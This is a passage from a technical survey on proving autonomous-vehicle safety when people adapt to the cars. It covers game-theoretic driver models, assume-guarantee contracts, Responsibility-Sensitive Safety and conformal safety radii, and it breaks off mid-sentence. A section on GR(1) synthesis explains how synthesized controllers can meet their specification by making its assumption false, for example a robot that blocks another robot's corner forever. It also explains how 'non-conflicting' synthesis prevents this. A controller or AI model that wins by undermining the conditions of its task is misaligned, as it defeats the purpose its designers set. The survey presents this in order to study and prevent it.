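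The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) recommends this model when it is clear who commits first, and Nash equilibria for manoeuvres such as merging, where drivers adjust to one another. A leader can also have many followers, as in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025), where a fleet operator predicts the equilibrium that human drivers will reach among themselves and then assigns routes to its vehicles.

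A follower may have several best responses, so engineers have to choose which one to assume. The pedestrian in the recurring example gains 1 − 1,000q by stepping out in front of a car that fails to yield with probability q. At q = 0.1%, the gain is zero, so stepping out and waiting are both best responses. The optimistic convention assumes that everyone waits, which gives no collisions. The pessimistic one assumes that everyone steps out, which gives 1,000 collisions per million passes, twice as many as with human drivers. A safety proof needs the pessimistic convention. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) breaks ties in the leader's favour, whereas *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) uses a worst-case rule.

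With q at 0.11%, stepping out leaves a pedestrian 0.1 units worse off on average, so everyone waits. The model therefore favours a car that deliberately fails to yield about once in every 900 times a pedestrian steps out. A leader benefits from a threat it is prepared to carry out, but safety requirements exist to prevent this threat.

Engineers also have to decide who leads. A binary input assigns the roles in the hardware tests, but two road users who have never met have no such input. If each believes it is the leader, it will expect the other to yield, and both will go.

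The assumption about the follower's response is harder to check. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) notes that traditional methods assume the leader knows this response exactly. Its controller for overtaking uses recordings from German highways to tune the predicted response and to allow for drivers who depart from it. Good results in use don't prove that the prediction is right. In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) proved that a leader who starts with a wrong model and corrects it partway through the game can have a lower total cost than one who knows the correct model from the start. Such cases were common enough to matter in their simulations of collision avoidance.

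### How rational drivers are

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) tests these models on about 44,000 decisions by about 4,000 road users at a busy urban intersection. It concludes that complete rationality is too strong an assumption for human driving. Of the models it compares, a Nash equilibrium with "quantal" errors fit best. In this model, people usually choose the better manoeuvre but sometimes make mistakes, with serious mistakes being less frequent. How well the models performed also depended heavily on the situation.

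In a common form of this model, the odds of choosing one action over another are exp(λ × gain), where λ measures how sensitive people are to the difference. In the recurring example, 1% of pedestrians step out in front of human drivers although they lose 49 units on average by doing so, which gives a λ of about 0.094. With the same λ, 52% would step out in front of the verified car, where they gain 0.9 units by doing so. This would cause 52 collisions per million passes, compared with the 1 predicted by the engineers' fixed model. Perfectly rational pedestrians would never step out in front of human drivers but always in front of the verified car, causing 100 collisions per million passes.

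The 52% should not be taken too literally. The model predicts a nearly even choice because a gain of 0.9 is small compared with the errors it assumes, but real people who barely notice a difference may keep their old habits. λ may not stay constant. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) criticises earlier models for fixing the error rate or making it decline on a set schedule, and proposes learning it from each interaction.

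Errors in the payoffs can matter as much as errors in people's reasoning. According to *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025), a Nash equilibrium may no longer be an equilibrium after small changes in the players' payoffs. If a pedestrian is almost indifferent between two actions, valuing saved time slightly more can completely change the predicted behaviour.

### When one player stops helping

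An equilibrium can also leave very little room for error. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, give a simple example in which two players control one quantity:

x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t).

If neither player acts, x grows by 5% per step. Each player is penalized for the square of its own actions and the square of the final x, so each would prefer that the other correct x. Under Nash equilibrium play, x shrinks by only about 2% per step for most of the run, so the players' combined correction is about −0.07x per step.

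Suppose the two players share the correction equally, at −0.035x each, and one withdraws. Each step then multiplies x by about 1.015. After 100 steps, x would be more than four times its starting value, whereas with both players it would have fallen to 13% of that value. In a microgrid, x might be a frequency error that two suppliers correct together. A proof that assumes both follow the equilibrium gives little assurance about what happens if one stops.

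Velasevic and colleagues' remedy is for a player to prepare for an imaginary opponent. Player 1 still has a prediction u₂ of what player 2 will do, but a fictitious adversary may replace it with any action d, at a price. Player 1 minimises

J₁ = max over d of [ cost₁(u₁, d) − m Σ (d(t) − u₂(t))² ].

The number m sets the penalty on the adversary for departing from the prediction. As m grows without limit, the adversary has to follow the prediction, which gives the ordinary Nash problem. As m falls to zero, the prediction stops mattering, and the problem becomes H-infinity control, a classical worst-case method. The second limit also requires a penalty s on the size of d, because otherwise the adversary could do unlimited damage. With both penalties, the adversary's total penalty is smallest when its action is m/(s + m) times the prediction. If m equals s, for example, player 1 prepares for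 departures from half the help it expects.

It follows directly from the definition that, whatever player 2 does, player 1's cost is at most J₁ plus m times the sum of the squared departures from the prediction, with a further term if there is a direct charge. This guarantee weakens gradually as the departures grow. It limits cost, and engineers would still need to know how far people might depart from the prediction to derive a limit on collisions.

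In the two-player example, Velasevic and colleagues make player 1 cautious, with m = 1.2, while player 2 continues to trust the prediction. The factor falls to about 0.464. Solving the equations shows that it falls because player 1 applies a correction of about −0.586x for most of the run, while player 2 adapts to its more careful partner by doing almost nothing. The system no longer depends on player 2's help, but over a long run player 1's costs are about 13 times those in the equal-sharing equilibrium.

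Caution can also reduce the number of equilibria, which helps a verifier because there is less behaviour to check. For two players who fix their actions in advance, there is a unique equilibrium if

(c₁₂c₂₁)² < 16 μ₁ν₁μ₂ν₂.

Here μᵢ measures how sharply player i's cost curves around its best action, νᵢ measures the same for its adversary, and the two c terms measure how strongly the penalties link the players. All the μ and ν terms must be positive. In one of the paper's test cases, with equal penalties and no direct charge, this condition holds when m is between about 1.2 and 6.8. Outside that range the equilibrium might still be unique, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

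When players react to the state over a fixed number of steps, the equilibrium is unique only if each player's and each adversary's problem is well behaved and the combined equations at every step have a single solution. These conditions apply to linear systems with quadratic costs. With no final step, the result covers only a bounded range of linear strategies. That range contains exactly one equilibrium if the direct charge is high enough and m is small enough, and the players reach it by repeatedly choosing their best responses.

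### What caution costs

All the experiments are simulations. In one, two agents have three steps to bring a quantity from 1 to 0, but a random bias distorts the second agent's actions. Over 100,000 runs, caution reduced the first agent's median cost from 5.18 to 4.40 and the 95th percentile from 43.74 to 33.03. It raised the cost in the luckiest runs, with the 5th percentile going from 0.07 to 0.65.

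Another experiment has a central agent connected to four others, all trying to reach a target. The table gives the central agent's cost.

| Central agent | Others behave as predicted | Two others turn hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the prediction | 2.45 | 19.70 |
| Cautious | 4.51 | 9.18 |

If these were the only two possibilities, the cautious controller would do better on average when the chance of hostility was above about 16%. But the comparison favours that controller, because the hostile agents use the attack it was designed to withstand, and people who adapt might find a different one.

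In a simulated platoon of four vehicles, caution changed how followers behaved only when the initial gaps were too small. Cautious followers then settled slightly above the desired gap of 20, while more trusting ones approached it from below. When the vehicles started at the desired spacing, both kinds behaved identically.

Velasevic and colleagues also report a "free lunch", in which players do better even when nobody departs from the prediction. In a simulated market where four firms choose how much to produce, each firm's return rose from 46.31 to 52.97 as m fell from 5 to 2, then dropped to 48.48 at m = 1. The firms gained because they all produced less, which would leave their customers with less to buy. A regulator of an electricity market might not consider that an improvement.

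### Drivers who reason a few steps ahead

Level-k models drop the assumption that people reach an equilibrium. A level-0 driver reacts without considering what others will do. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver to level-1 drivers, and so on. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) points out that a level-k driver may do badly against anyone who isn't at level k − 1.

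In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) built a simulator from such drivers to test automated-driving software. Their level-0 drivers stayed in lane and braked when the car ahead was too close. They created a level-1 driver by training a program in level-0 traffic, rewarding it mainly for keeping other cars out of a 6-by-2-metre safety zone, and also for speed, distance and smooth driving. They trained level-2 drivers the same way in level-1 traffic, and stopped there because earlier experiments had rarely found people at level 3.

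The researchers then tested two published control methods on a simulated three-lane highway. One, which they called a Stackelberg policy, chose the best action against the worst responses of the two cars behind it. The other compared 49 two-step plans, assuming that other cars would hold their speed and lane. When all the traffic was level-0, no car entered the test car's safety zone under either method. With a mix of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, cars often entered it under both. Many of these violations occurred when the test car changed lanes to overtake just as the car ahead moved the same way, or as a car two lanes over moved into the same space.

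Li and colleagues also used the simulator to tune the second method. With 20 cars on the road, the best settings reduced the share of 200-second runs with a violation from 31.8% to 27.5%. The remaining violations suggest that the method was inadequate for this traffic, since it planned as though other drivers would not respond to the car it controlled.

Later work made the drivers more varied. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2019) extended level-k testing to junctions without traffic lights. In *Act to Reason* (2021), drivers choose their level of reasoning as conditions change, which significantly reduced collisions in simulation. *CHARMS* (2025) kept the assumption that drivers think everyone else is one level below them, citing evidence of human overconfidence. *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) instead uses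 a language model to generate a driving style for each simulated driver.

It is still unclear how many drivers reason at each level. Li and colleagues took their 10-60-30 mixture from an experiment on coordination games, not from traffic. A 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describes estimating the mixture from recorded driving only as a possibility. Sarkar and Czarnecki compared two level-k models with the Nash model with errors, and neither fitted their intersection data as well.

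Adaptation may also take people past level 2. In the recurring example, pedestrians with their old habits are level-0, a car designed around those habits is level-1, and pedestrians who learn to step out in front of it are level-2. If the next software update responds to them, it is level-3, and pedestrians who get used to that update are level-4. Pedestrians can reach level 4 without reasoning four steps ahead, because they only have to notice how the car behaves after each update.

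When a simulation produces a violation, engineers can study the sequence of events and check whether real drivers could produce it. A run without a violation shows only that none occurred in that run. Even if all 10,000 runs at one traffic density had been free of violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate would be 0.03% per run, or about one violation every 185 hours of driving. Those runs amount to roughly 28,000 miles, while Li and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as reliable as human drivers. More runs would tighten the bound, but only for the simulated population. The two control methods had no violations in level-0 traffic, but had some once other drivers began to change lanes.

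## Contracts that state how participants will behave

One of the controllers that failed in simulated traffic had planned as though other cars would hold their speed and lane. An assume-guarantee contract puts a condition like that in writing, next to the result that depends on it. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, define a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it must deliver whenever A holds. For the passing car in the invented example, driving at 10 m/s, the contract is:

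- A: a pedestrian standing 2 m from the lane enters it at no more than 1 m/s.
- G: the car and the pedestrian do not collide.

The 1 m/s limit comes from the worst-case calculation. A controller implements the contract if "A implies G" is true for it, and an environment is valid if A is true in it. Engineers can prove the implication, but not that pedestrians will satisfy A.

### Replacing and combining components

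A contract refines another if engineers can use it in the other's place. *Pacti* (2023) defines this through implementations and environments: (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if every implementation of the first also implements the second, and every valid environment of the second is valid for the first. In symbols,

A′ ⇒ A and (G ∨ ¬A) ⇒ (G′ ∨ ¬A′).

The refined component works in at least as many environments and delivers at least as much. Suppose a new model of the car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 5 m/s². It stops in 11.25 m instead of 15 m, so it can handle pedestrians who enter at up to about 1.27 m/s, and its contract refines the original.

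Contracts also combine. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) first puts each contract in a form where G includes every behaviour that violates A. The combined contract is then

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂).

The whole system needs both assumptions, except where the components' guarantees already rule out a violation. In Narter and colleagues' emergency-braking example, a supervisor decides whether the vehicle should move, slow down or stop, and a second component carries out the commands. The second component assumes that it will keep receiving commands to move, and the supervisor guarantees this. But the supervisor assumes that the road ahead will keep becoming clear, which no component guarantees, so this remains an assumption about traffic. The study that inspired the example assumed only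 that urgent hazards and milder warnings would each keep ending, so the two could alternate forever and the car might never move.

Contracts that rely on each other need more care. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each follows the contract "if the other eventually goes, I eventually go". If both wait forever, both assumptions are false, so both drivers have kept their contracts. The combined contract guarantees only that both go or neither does.

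Contracts can depend on each other when they state safety properties, because a safety property is breached at a definite moment. If two drivers start in their lanes, and each stays in lane at the next step provided that the other has done so up to now, neither can be the first to leave. A liveness property, such as each driver eventually crossing a bridge, has no such moment, so at least one driver needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on the other. For example, one driver could guarantee to go after ten seconds if the bridge is empty.

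### When people break the assumption

If a pedestrian enters at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, the assumption A is false, so "A implies G" is true whatever the car does. Even a car that sped up towards the pedestrian would implement the contract, so the certificate doesn't cover what happens next.

A contract can also lose its whole guarantee when one assumption fails. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut, the robot can meet this specification without cleaning anything, though its owner would presumably want it to clean the rooms it can reach. The paper proposes changing the robot's strategy during operation, depending on which assumptions hold.

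Engineers can write a second contract with a weaker assumption and a weaker guarantee. For instance, if a pedestrian enters at up to 2.5 m/s, the car might have to brake or hold its speed, whichever gives the lower impact speed. This rules out speeding up, but not a collision.

### Controllers that make the assumption false

When software synthesises a controller from a contract, the controller may be able to satisfy the contract by preventing A from holding. This problem is well known for specifications in GR(1), the fragment of temporal logic that also makes equilibrium checks easier. With □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", a GR(1) specification has the form

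(φ_init ∧ □φ_inv ∧ □◇φ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇φₘ) ⇒ (ψ_init ∧ □ψ_inv ∧ □◇ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇ψₙ).

The left side of the contract is the assumption and the right side is the guarantee. Each has a condition on the initial state, a condition that must always hold, and goals that must be met repeatedly. Synthesizing a controller takes time proportional to the square of the number of states.

Suppose the assumption is that a crossing keeps becoming clear, and the guarantee is that the car keeps getting through. A car that parks on the crossing satisfies this specification, because the crossing never becomes clear again and the guarantee is required only if the assumption holds.

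Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a six-cell maze with a narrow middle passage. The controlled robot had to keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. An existing tool, slugs, produced a strategy in which the controlled robot waits for the other to leave its corner, moves in and stays there forever. The other robot can then never return to that corner, so the assumption fails, which satisfies the specification. In the larger mazes where blocking was possible, the standard algorithm blocked the other robot every time.

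Majumdar and colleagues therefore add a requirement called non-conflictingness: after any finite history that the strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to achieve its recurring goals. With this requirement, the controlled robot in the six-cell maze waits for the other to pass and then takes its turn. The new algorithm was about ten times slower than the standard one on these problems. In a maze of 3 columns and 20 rows, it took 201 seconds and produced a strategy with 5,799 states, compared with 21 seconds and 64 states for the standard algorithm, whose strategy blocked the other robot. Much of this difference comes from doing the task instead of blocking. When the researchers let the other robot jump over the controlled one, so that blocking no longer worked, the standard algorithm needed 3,926 states.

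Obliging games, an earlier approach, also require the controller to leave the environment a way to reach its goals. According to Majumdar and colleagues, they are harder to win because the controller has to meet its own specification even if the environment violates the assumptions made about it.

Leaving participants a way to keep A doesn't mean they can or will use it. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a robot that must recharge its battery on the way might be unable to take the one route left open. A car that stops with its nose on the crossing leaves pedestrians a route around the back, but many will walk in front.

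### Assumptions that depended on the old controller

Deploying the controller can make assumption A false, just as it can make a fixed environment model false. Suppose engineers base A on footage of a street with human drivers, where pedestrians wait 2 m from the lane and enter slowly. Those pedestrians may be checking whether the driver has seen them. If so, they would have no reason to hesitate around a car that always detects them.

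*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that even a simulator that predicts one driving policy's accident rate almost perfectly may leave out how human drivers react to an odd manoeuvre that only a new policy performs.

Refinement has the same weakness. The car with better brakes can safely replace the old one wherever pedestrians keep to 1 m/s. But if pedestrians learn about the brakes and start entering at 1.4 m/s, the new car can neither stop nor clear their path when it is between 9.8 and 11.25 m away. The new car is then unsafe, even though its contract is better in every respect and the old car was safe among more cautious pedestrians. The theory is correct, but it doesn't cover this case because it compares the two cars in the same surroundings.

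Krishna and colleagues assume that the controller's strategy doesn't affect which assumptions participants satisfy, as long as it leaves participants able to satisfy them all. That may be reasonable for doors, but it is doubtful for pedestrians who watch the car.

### The best-reply test

An assumption about people therefore needs its own support. One test is to ask whether keeping A is each participant's best reply to the controller that engineers will actually deploy. If it isn't, physics, law or a penalty has to enforce A. Let uᵢ(a, C) be the payoff that participant i expects from action a around controller C. The test is

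uᵢ(keep A, C) > uᵢ(b, C) − expected penalty for b

for every action b that breaks A and that the participant is physically able to take. The inequality is strict because a participant who is indifferent may do either.

The 1 m/s limit fails this test. Suppose a pedestrian gains 0.1 units by walking at 1.4 m/s instead of 1 m/s. With the original car, walking faster is dangerous only if the pedestrian sets off while the car is between 9.8 and 15 m away, which lasts about half a second. A pedestrian who looks first and avoids that half-second gains 0.1 units at no risk, and so has an incentive to break A. If the police caught 1% of those who walked too fast, a fine would have to exceed 10 units to remove the incentive. A fence with a staggered gap, which nobody can get through quickly, would enforce the limit physically.

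People act on the risk they perceive. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 units, a pedestrian will hurry even during the dangerous half-second if they believe the chance of a collision is below 0.01%. Someone who has seen the car stop for everybody may well believe this. Engineers can't correct the belief by changing A, but they could make the car's limits easier to see, for example with a signal that it can no longer stop.

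Engineers should repeat the test for groups and for cases where others have already broken A, because a pedestrian who keeps to the limit when alone might break it when a crowd surges forward.

### Looking for the weakest assumption

People are more likely to meet an assumption that requires less of them. Contract algebra has an operation, the quotient, that calculates the least demanding contract a missing component must satisfy for it and an existing component to meet a target contract together. If the target is "no collision, whatever happens" and the existing component is the passing car, the quotient requires the pedestrian to enter at no more than 1 m/s, provided that the car keeps its own contract. This requirement is only as lenient as the assumption A that engineers wrote. For GR(1) contracts, Narter and colleagues' algorithm may also return a stricter requirement than necessary,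 because the exact quotient may not be expressible in GR(1).

Nayak (2026), in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, computes assumptions from the game and requires them to have three properties. An assumption is sufficient if it lets the controller meet its specification from every state where cooperation could achieve it. It is implementable if participants can keep it whatever the controller does, which also prevents the controller from winning by breaking it. It is permissive if every run that meets the controller's specification also satisfies the assumption.

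Such assumptions are simple restrictions on participants' moves in the graph. Participants must never make some moves, and may make others only finitely many times. For certain groups of moves, if participants keep reaching the states where those moves are available, they must keep choosing at least one from the group. Earlier work used separate requirements for single moves, which can force a participant to keep making two different moves when either would do. Nayak's algorithm finds a permissive assumption in polynomial time, even for parity games.

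For the passing car, a permissive assumption would drop the general speed limit and forbid only the entries that the car can't handle. It would bar a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s from setting off while the car is 9.8 to 15 m away. This assumption passes the best-reply test for a pedestrian who understands the danger, because breaking it risks 1,000 units to gain 0.1. However, it is harder to follow, because few people can judge 15 m to the nearest metre.

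When several participants have goals of their own, Nayak lets them negotiate contracts. Let Φₚ be player p's goal, Ψₚ the restrictions that player p accepts, and Ψ₋ₚ the restrictions that everyone else accepts. Player p's contract is

Ψₚ ∧ (Ψ₋ₚ ⇒ Φₚ).

Each player always follows its own restrictions, and reaches its goal if the others follow theirs. The algorithm tightens the restrictions until every player can fulfil its contract alone. In the cooperative version, players accept restrictions because others need them. In the rational version, they accept only restrictions that serve their own goals, though these may happen to help others. The cooperative version finishes in polynomial time, while the rational one may never finish.

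One of Nayak's examples has a cooperative contract but no rational one. The first player needs the game to keep returning to a certain state. The second needs the game to eventually stay within a pair of states that includes that one. The second player could keep returning to the first player's state and still meet its own goal, but once that goal is secure it "has no incentive to help". The cooperative contract fails the strict best-reply test because it depends on the second player choosing to help when either choice would meet its goal.

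Nayak also applied the cooperative contracts to a robot arm that takes turns with a person to place blocks on a grid of nine cells. The robot has to keep returning to an arrangement in which most cells are full and no two full cells are adjacent. The person wants to form a diagonal, but the robot isn't told this. If each kept building a different pattern, they could undo each other's moves forever. The robot therefore adapts to what the person is building as long as the contract allows it. It suggests a change, such as removing a particular block, only when it can't make progress otherwise. The robot is certain to complete its task if the person eventually follows its suggestions, but people whose goal conflicts with the robot's have little reason to follow them. Nayak also tested the method in a cooking game, but with simulated people, so the results don't show how often real people would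 comply.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Nobody can negotiate with every driver on public roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which instead turns common-sense duties into mathematical rules. Drivers must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or take the right of way by force. They must take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if they can without causing another. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes these duties as a contract among everyone on the road. Each car must respect them, and the proof that it is safe depends on others doing so too.

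For two cars in one lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = max{0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or more. B is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains, a car at a safe distance may drive in any way within its limits on acceleration and braking. If the distance becomes unsafe, it must make a prescribed "proper response", in this case braking.

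Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 s for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. The table applies the formula to two cars at equal speed and shows how much the result depends on B, which is an assumption about the other driver.

| Speed of both cars | Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | Front car may stop instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10.9 m | 12.1 m | 17.1 m |
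| 20 m/s | 34.1 m | 39.1 m | 59.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 69.9 m | 81.1 m | 126.1 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher B covers more real behaviour but makes the car extremely defensive, and argue that regulators should set such values. In practice there is some slack, because b is comfortable braking and the rear car could brake harder in an emergency.

The rules avoid circular reasoning by using induction over time. If the cars start at a safe distance, the proper response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again, and the argument then repeats. On a road where all lanes run the same way, a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately. Each response limits the car's acceleration, and the lowest limit satisfies them all. This fails in the worst-case example, where the car must brake for one pedestrian and keep going for the other. Shalev-Shwartz and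 colleagues found similar conflicts where roads cross or merge and needed separate definitions for those places.

### Not causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if every car followed the rules. Their aim is that a car following the rules never causes an accident. Among human drivers it could still be in one, because a car boxed in on a highway can't escape if its neighbours close in. Hasuo adds that the rules could settle liability, since whoever broke them would be at fault.

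A guarantee that the car won't cause a crash is easier to keep as people adapt, because it depends only on the car's own conduct, but it doesn't limit how many people get hurt. In the invented example, collisions rose from 1 to 60 per million passes once pedestrians began stepping out. If every pedestrian who stepped out were at fault under the rules, the car would count as causing none of these collisions, either before or after pedestrians changed their behavior. A city that wants fewer injuries needs a limit on all collisions, including those where someone else is at fault under the rules.

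The duty to avoid a crash where possible narrows this gap. It applies even when another driver has broken the rules, although the car plans its escape by assuming that the other driver will carry on much as before. The same duty makes it easier to take advantage of the car. Liability might deter a driver from causing a crash, but it doesn't deter cutting in if the car behind always brakes in time. In the robotaxi recordings, a driver cutting in typically left 7.58 m in front of the Waymo and was going 6.9 km/h faster than it. If the Waymo were travelling at 10 m/s, the formula with Hasuo's values would require about 8.3 m. A car following the rule would have to drop back, which would leave more room for the next driver to cut in.

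### What is reasonably foreseeable

The engineering association IEEE has tried to standardise which assumptions a car may use about other road users. Its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, defines a minimum set of assumptions about their "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour in a list of driving situations. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the assumptions concern how road users move, and the list includes situations with pedestrians, cyclists and blocked views but is not exhaustive. IEEE says an amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions.

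The standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system or cover errors in perception or prediction, according to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*. Regulators don't set the assumptions, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted them to. IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists eight voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. The companies know the technology best, but they also benefit from assumptions that let their cars drive less cautiously.

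"Reasonably foreseeable" could cover adaptation, since people can be expected to learn what a car does. But values measured among human drivers describe people who haven't yet learned it. IEEE 3321 includes guidance on updating assumptions as a situation unfolds over seconds, whereas the Autopilot drivers adapted over weeks. To account for this slower learning, engineers would have to remeasure walking speeds and following distances among people who have lived with the cars, and do so again when an update changes how the cars drive.

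## Statistical guarantees when a new policy changes behaviour

Engineers can remeasure people's behaviour after a software update to learn how they respond to the current controller, but they need a guarantee for the next one. Statistical methods can bound the chance of an accident from recorded behaviour, without a theory of what people want. The usual versions assume that people will behave after deployment as they did in the recordings. Researchers have recently extended these methods to cases where a new policy (the rule by which the controller chooses its actions) changes that behaviour.

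### A safety radius from recorded errors

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction. Suppose a car predicts the path of each pedestrian it meets. Engineers record N encounters, the calibration trajectories, and give each one a score equal to the largest prediction error at any moment:

s = max over t of ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖,

where ŷ(t) is the predicted position and y(t) the actual one. They sort the scores and take the one with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the chance of error they accept. This score is the safety radius. The planner keeps the car that much further from the predicted path than it would if predictions were perfect. With 99 encounters and α = 10%, the radius is the 90th smallest score.

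The method works for any predictor, even a bad one, because it relies only on ranking. It requires the scores of the 99 recorded encounters and the next one to be exchangeable, which means that they would be just as probable in any other order. Independent encounters between the same car and the same population satisfy this condition. The next score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest recorded score is at least 90%.

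The 90% is an average over all the recordings that engineers might have made, and an unlucky set can give a radius that is too small. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a stricter version, which achieves the target with confidence 1 − δ in the particular recordings. It replaces α with

ᾱ = α − √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

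With 1,000 recordings, α = 10% and δ = 5%, ᾱ is 6.1%, so the radius is the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st.

### What happens when the car uses the radius

A car that keeps an extra 0.6 m from pedestrians takes different paths and slows at different moments from the car in the recordings. Pedestrians respond to those differences, so the new encounters no longer belong in the same ranking as the old ones. Changing the radius changes the policy and therefore how people behave, which in turn changes the radius needed.

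Let T(r) be the radius that engineers would need once a car with radius r is on the street. T reduces the response map R to a single number. As an invented example, suppose T(r) = 0.6 + 0.5r, in metres. A car deployed with a radius of 2 m then needs only 1.6 m. If engineers deploy 1.6 m, people's response lowers the requirement to 1.4 m, then to 1.3 m, and the sequence tends to 1.2 m, where the radius deployed equals the radius needed. The distance from 1.2 m halves each time because the slope of T is 0.5. With a slope above 1, the steps grow. If T(r) = 1.1r − 0.12, the two radii are still equal at 1.2 m, but starting at 2 m leads to 2.08 m, then 2.17 m, and eventually to a car that can't pass anyone.

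Convergence doesn't make the early rounds safe. In the first example, starting at 2 m is safe throughout because every radius is larger than necessary. If engineers start with no margin, they measure that they need 0.6 m, deploy that, and find they now need 0.9 m. They deploy 0.9 m and then need 1.05 m. The radius is too small in every round and becomes sufficient only in the limit.

### Recalibrating until the radius settles

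Two papers from November 2025 deal with this circularity in different ways. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit calibrate in rounds. In each round, they deploy the car, record how others respond, and compute a new radius for each prediction step. A smoothing rule moves each radius only part of the way to its new value, and the rounds continue until the radii stop changing.

Their convergence theorem uses two sensitivity constants. L_MPC limits how much people's behaviour changes when the radius changes, and L_CP limits how much the computed radius changes when behaviour does. They measure changes in behaviour by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the outcomes of one distribution to obtain the other. If

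L_MPC × L_CP < 1,

every round shrinks the remaining difference by at least that factor, and the process converges to a single fixed point. The probability guarantee applies there. It also applies separately to each of the ten steps that the planner looks ahead, so the chance that all ten predictions hold may be lower.

Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles that start on a circle and head for roughly the opposite side. They accepted a 15% chance of error with two vehicles and 10% with three. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and there are no collisions.

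| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Positions outside the radius | Success | Collisions, three vehicles | Positions outside the radius | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radius | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with a retrained predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

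A single calibration was far too conservative with two vehicles, where some runs ended in deadlock, and far too optimistic with three, all of which used a radius. Engineers therefore couldn't have corrected it by always adjusting it in the same direction.

The early rounds were poor. With three vehicles and a retrained predictor, 71% of positions were outside the radius in the first round, then 27%, 12% and 7%. Vehicles collided in 5.8% of first-round runs. These collisions harm no one in a simulation, but running the first round on a street would put real pedestrians at risk.

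Without retraining, the three-vehicle radii met the stopping rule after four rounds but began to change again when the researchers continued the process, so they concluded that this fixed point was unstable. The theorem rules out an unstable fixed point, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed in this simulation, but an engineer who stopped at round four would have seen no sign of that failure.

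### A margin for the next policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every round to be safe. They measure the radius q_j that people's behaviour requires under the present policy π_j. Before deploying π_{j+1}, they add the most by which the change of policy could increase anyone's score:

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖.

The norm is the largest difference between the two policies' control inputs at any time step, and β limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of that difference. The technique comes from work on adversarial attacks, with the policy update replacing the attacker.

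The planner needs r_{j+1} to compute π_{j+1}, which appears on the right-hand side, so the inequality is itself circular. A computer can search for the smallest radius that satisfies it. Alternatively, if the policy changes by at most L_U per metre of radius, the constants combine into κ = βL_U. When κ is below 1, the smallest radius that is certain to be enough is

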